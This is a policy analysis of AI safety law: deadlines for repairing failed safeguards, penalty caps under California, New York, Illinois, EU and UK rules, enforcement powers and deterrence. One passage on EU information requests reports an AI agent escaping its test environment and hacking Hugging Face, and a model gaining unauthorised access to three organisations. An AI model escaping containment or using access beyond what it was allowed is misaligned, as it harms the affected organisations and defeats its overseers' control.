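A fixed repair deadline would be easy to understand and hard to evade. Under a standard of reasonable speed, a company can always say that it is still working on the problem, and an authority may need a year to show otherwise. Nobody can say when X should have finished repairing Grok, and eleven months after the Grok images appeared, neither Ofcom nor the Commission had decided whether X had acted properly. By contrast, a victim who complains under the Take It Down Act knows after 48 hours whether the platform has met its obligation.

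A single repair deadline would not work because repairs differ too much. A missing word in a filter may take an hour to correct, while Google needed six months for its image model. A company with 14 days to repair a model would probably add a crude filter just before the deadline, block many harmless requests, and declare the problem fixed. The law would also have to define when a safeguard counts as repaired. Hardly any generator would pass if one successful attempt in 15,000 counted as a failure, but tolerating one in 100 would give people little protection.

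Software security offers a partial model. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, or seven days if attackers are already exploiting it. The threat of publication is credible in both cases, and the second limit is shorter because people are already being harmed. Publication would be a poor threat against an image generator, though, because it would teach more users how to digitally undress people.

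The best rule would probably set a fixed deadline for containment and a flexible one for repair. Once a company can reproduce a serious failure, it would have 48 hours to stop it, by suspending the feature if nothing narrower works. It would then tell the authority when it expects to finish the repair, and keep the restriction in place until the repair passed a retest on variants of the failure. The company would have a strong reason to work quickly, because its own feature would stay restricted, but less reason to rush out a superficial fix.

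Such a rule could do harm if it were too blunt. A competitor or an angry user might send false reports to force a suspension, so the time limit should start only when somebody has reproduced the failure. A company could then try to avoid reproducing it, so the authority should be able to run the test itself, as Ofcom did with X. Switching off all of Service A over one dangerous answer about a medicine would deprive millions of people of a useful service. In that case, containment should mean restricting answers about that medicine.

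Developers of open-weight models would need a different rule, because they can't suspend a model running on other people's computers. They could reasonably have 48 hours to stop distributing the faulty version and warn the companies known to use it. Operators that run the model on their own websites could then contain the failure.

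## Penalties and who can impose them

Some laws cap the fine for breaching these duties at an amount per violation, others at an amount per person affected, and European laws mostly at a share of the company's worldwide turnover. Several authorities can also block or suspend a service.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Who can impose or seek it | Can an injured person sue under this law? |
|---|---|---|---|
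| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | No express right, except for employees who suffer retaliation |
| New York and Illinois frontier laws | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general | No |
| California SB 1119 | $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, $15,000 if intentional | Attorney general, district attorneys, some city and county lawyers | Yes, for some violations |
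| US Take It Down Act, removal duty | $53,088 per violation | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | No |
| EU ban on intimate imagery | €35 million or 7% of turnover | AI Office or national authority | Not under the AI Act |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of turnover | European Commission, through the AI Office | Not under the AI Act |
| EU Digital Services Act | 6% of turnover | Commission for the largest platforms, national regulators for others | Yes, for losses a violation causes |
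| UK Online Safety Act | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue | Ofcom | No |

### A cap for each violation

Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, a large frontier developer risks a penalty if it fails to publish a required document, report an incident, commission its audit or follow its own framework. A first violation would cost Service A's owner at most $1 million, or 0.02% of its $5 billion annual revenue. California's cap is also $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but it doesn't rise for repeat violations.

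The total penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations, which the Act doesn't specify. Suppose Service A's owner releases 20 substantially modified models in Illinois without the required reports. If the court treats the first release as a first violation and the other 19 as later ones, the maximum is $58 million. If a violation counts as a later one only after a court has punished an earlier one, the maximum is $20 million. If the court treats all 20 releases as one violation, it is $1 million.

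An amendment to New York's RAISE Act cut the penalty caps from $10 million and $30 million to the current $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the new stakes "modest". When Illinois adopted the same caps, its attorney general, Kwame Raoul, said "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", Fisher Phillips reported.

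Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the main penalty clauses in Illinois and New York cover only large developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that concealed an incident would break the law without risking a fine under those clauses.

### An amount for each affected child

SB 1119 multiplies the penalty by the number of children affected. If one violation affected 2,000 children, Service B could owe up to $10 million for negligence or $30 million, its entire annual revenue, if it acted intentionally. The same sums would be 0.2% and 0.6% of Service A's annual revenue.

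The final text on GovBuddy applies these amounts to "each" violation, so breaking two rules could double the total. The text doesn't define an "affected" child. Suppose Service B accidentally left the chatbot's memory on for all 30,000 of its Californian users under 18. If all of them count as affected, the maximum for negligence is $150 million, five times the company's annual revenue. If only children who suffered some harm count, the maximum could be a small fraction of that.

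### A share of worldwide turnover

When a fine is capped at a percentage of turnover, larger companies face higher maximums. Service C's network has a turnover of €3 billion, so it could be fined up to €210 million under the EU ban and €180 million under the Digital Services Act. The UK maximum would be about €300 million if all its revenue qualified. The total may be less than the sum of these figures, because EU law restricts punishing a company twice for the same conduct.

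Service A's owner could pay a fine of up to $150 million for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, 150 times the Illinois cap for a first violation. The power to impose such fines took effect on 2 August, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

Where the AI Act gives both a fixed sum and a percentage, the maximum fine is normally the higher of the two. For small and medium-sized companies, which have fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover or assets, it is the lower, as Jarovsky explains. If Service B qualifies, its maximum fine for violating the ban is 7% of its revenue, or $2.1 million. Without this rule, the maximum would be €35 million, which is more than its annual revenue.

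The 2026 amendment applies the lower figure to most violations by "small mid-caps", the next size up, but not to prohibited practices such as making intimate imagery (Council of the EU, 2026). A company with 240 employees and a turnover of €50 million risks a fine of up to €3.5 million for a prohibited practice. If it grows to 260 employees and stays at that size, the maximum rises to €35 million.

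Article 101, which sets the fines for developers of general-purpose models, has no such rule for small companies. A start-up with a turnover of €5 million could in theory be fined €15 million, three times its turnover.

### Orders to block or suspend a service

An order to stop offering a service can cost far more than a fine. If a quarter of Service A's revenue came from the EU, each day of a complete block there would cost about $3.4 million. After 44 days the loss would reach $150 million, the same as the largest fine.

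On 11 September 2026, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall AI models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. In the UK, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies, advertisers or internet providers to stop serving a website.

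Italy has used both a block and a fine against ChatGPT. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made the chatbot unavailable in Italy. The company restored access about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and asking users their ages. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The block led OpenAI to change the product, but it also cut off Italians who were using ChatGPT harmlessly.

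### What the authorities can do

National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also lists the European Data Protection Supervisor as an enforcer, for AI systems that EU institutions use. The notice describes an online tool that anyone can use to complain about a system the AI Office supervises, and a secure tool for whistleblowers at AI companies.

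For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office can demand documents, enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. It must send a company its preliminary findings before deciding that the company broke the law. The company can offer commitments during the investigation, and if the office makes them binding, the case closes without a finding.

If the company delays, the office can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which for Service C is about €411,000 a day. The company can challenge any of these penalties at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase them.

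In the United States, only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties under the three frontier laws. Under SB 1119, local prosecutors can sue for them too, and their offices can keep the money they win. Someone is therefore more likely to sue if the attorney general is busy, but an office short of money may be tempted to favour cases with many affected children. Of these prosecutors, only the attorney general can ask for a court order to change the chatbot.

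### What injured people can claim

Under SB 1119, a child who suffers actual harm can sue for compensation and lawyers' fees, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. The violation must concern the crisis protocol, safeguards such as usage reminders, the default settings, the notice that the chatbot is an AI, or the banned behaviours. Emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000.

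For example, the mother of the 15-year-old who harmed himself after weeks of conversations with Service B's companion could sue if the operator's failure to take reasonable measures to prevent the companion from encouraging self-harm led to his injury. She could not sue under SB 1119 merely because the operator had skipped its risk assessment, even if a proper one would have revealed the danger.

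California's older chatbot law, SB 243, imposes fewer duties but lets an injured user claim at least $1,000 per violation. This helps people whose losses are hard to put a figure on.

The Legal Examiner (2026) criticises the Illinois Act for giving people harmed by AI no right to sue under it. New York's law also rules out private claims. Both laws leave other legal remedies intact, so a victim can still sue for negligence. Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that California's SB 53 does not expressly bar private claims, although only the attorney general can seek its civil penalties.

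In Europe, the revised Product Liability Directive may matter more to victims than the AI Act. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused damage, but does not have to prove negligence. Damage includes medically recognised harm to a person's mental health.

### What excuses or reduces a penalty

The good-faith defences in the frontier laws are narrow. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a developer isn't liable for a false statement about catastrophic risk if the statement was reasonable at the time and made in good faith. Illinois has the same rule, and neither state extends it to a late incident report or a missing framework. New York also expressly lets a large developer argue that somebody else caused the harm, which could help Service A if a customer had disabled its safeguards.

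A developer that follows an approved federal standard is also protected, although in New York and California this covers only incident reporting.

SB 1119's civil penalties apply only to negligent or intentional violations. An operator that took proper care might still have to change its chatbot, but it would not owe these penalties. The statute has no cure period (time to correct a violation before a penalty applies). Under Texas's AI law, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation and confirm the repair in writing before suing.

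A cure period works for mistakes such as an incomplete notice, which a company will usually correct quickly to avoid a lawsuit. It is poorly suited to serious harm. If Service B's companion encouraged children to starve themselves, giving the company 60 days to correct it would not help those already in hospital, and every company could in effect avoid a penalty the first time it caused such harm.

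A company without a formal defence can often still reduce its penalty. EU authorities must consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate and how far the company cooperated. For general-purpose models, the Commission also considers commitments made under the code of practice. In *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2005), the California Supreme Court listed a company's ability to pay as a factor in deciding whether a penalty is constitutionally excessive. Service B would rely on that case if a prosecutor asked for $150 million.

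### The EU's first information requests

The Commission's first move under the AI Act was to request information from AI companies. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent the requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The questions covered safety, security and how the companies train their models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) adds copyright.

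The document was titled "Simple request for information". In the parallel rules for AI systems, that term means a request a company may decline, though any answer it gives must be correct. The AI Office can follow up with a binding decision.

In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office had asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links the requests, which went to OpenAI and Anthropic, to two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the companies supplied voluntarily insufficient.

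Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that its rules for general-purpose models apply to models on the EU market, but a model that escapes from a test may not have been released yet. If the Commission fines either company, it should expect a long court dispute over whether the Act applies.

### Other cases in 2025 and 2026

Fines against other AI services have mostly been small, and several came from laws written before chatbots were common.

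- **Replika:** In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind this companion chatbot, €5 million. It found that Luka had no proper legal basis for using people's data and no effective age checks. A fine of that size would be a heavy blow to Service B.
- **Nudification sites:** In November 2025 Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran one of these sites, £50,000 for lacking age checks and £5,000 for not answering an information request. San Francisco's city attorney also sued the operators of several such sites, and one of them, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000.
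- **Character.AI:** In January 2026 this companion service and Google agreed to settle lawsuits by several families whose children had died or harmed themselves. They didn't disclose the terms, so other companies cannot tell how expensive such a case might be.
- **Take It Down Act:** Gizmodo reports that a 37-year-old man from Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under the Act, in April 2026. He had used more than 120 AI platforms and models to make and share sexual images. The conviction punished a user, and the Act's removal duty for platforms did not start until the following month.

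In 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots and protected children. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

### Whether the fines can deter large companies

A company that thinks only about money will weigh the gain from a violation against the likely penalty. Suppose Service A's owner could earn an extra $20 million by skipping tests it promised in its framework and releasing a model four weeks early. If California, New York and Illinois each imposed their maximum for a first violation, it would pay $3 million and keep $17 million. The EU's $150 million maximum would make the shortcut unprofitable only if the company saw at least a 13% chance of paying the full amount.

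That chance depends partly on staffing. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, about one for each company that received the August requests. The AI Office can appoint outside experts, but examining a frontier model properly would occupy several people for weeks.

Penalties per violation can also be too low to deter platforms. Service C would owe the FTC at most $5.3 million if it ignored 100 valid removal requests. Kaylee Williams, the researcher who criticised the burden on victims, told Gizmodo that companies might absorb such costs, as many have done.

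Defenders of modest fines can point out that a company loses more than the fine. A public finding that Service A's owner broke its own safety promises could drive away hospitals and banks, and it would give injured people useful evidence in court. Private claims can also exceed anything a regulator imposes. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers over pirated books, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Copyright law made that possible by setting damages for each work. But under SB 1119 each child has to prove an actual loss, so a comparable settlement is less likely.

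Very high penalties could also make companies more secretive. If Service A's owner reports an incident on time, it won't be fined under the Illinois Act for the incident, but it might be fined for breaking its framework. A much larger fine for breaking the framework would give the company more reason to hide the incident. Legislators could avoid this by reserving the largest penalties for concealment. In Illinois, the fine for a first-time violator who conceals a disaster could currently be as low as the fine for failing to publish a routine report.

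OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported. Perhaps its penalties don't worry them, but they may also have wanted competitors to follow rules they already largely followed.

### Whether the fines could bankrupt small companies

The German AI Association (2026), an industry group, argues that the AI Act's implementation has disproportionately burdened European start-ups and smaller companies. The EU's lower maximum partly addresses this complaint, because a fine of 7% of turnover would hurt Service B but probably not close it. SB 1119 has no comparable limit. The penalty for an intentional violation affecting 2,000 children could bankrupt Service B unless a court reduced it, and start-ups may exclude teenagers to avoid even a small risk of that.

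A penalty that forces a company to close is hard to dispute when the company deliberately harmed 2,000 children, but much harder to justify when a start-up carelessly chose the wrong default setting. Increasing a penalty also stops adding deterrence once it exceeds what the company is worth. A company worth $20 million can't lose more than that, so its owners will treat a possible fine of $30 million much like one of $150 million.

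The EU's fines may be too small to deter small companies. Under the EU's ban, a nudification app with a turnover of €1 million faces a maximum fine of €70,000, which its owners might regard as a business expense. They could also close the company and reopen the site under another name. An order to withdraw the app, together with pressure on its payment providers and web hosts, is likely to achieve more against such a business than a fine.

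SB 1119 would be fairer to small companies, with little loss of deterrence, if it capped total penalties for negligence at a share of revenue. With a cap of 10%, Service B would risk at most $3 million for a careless mistake, however many children it affected. The cap should not apply to intentional violations, because a company could then work out in advance whether it could afford the maximum penalty for deliberate harm.
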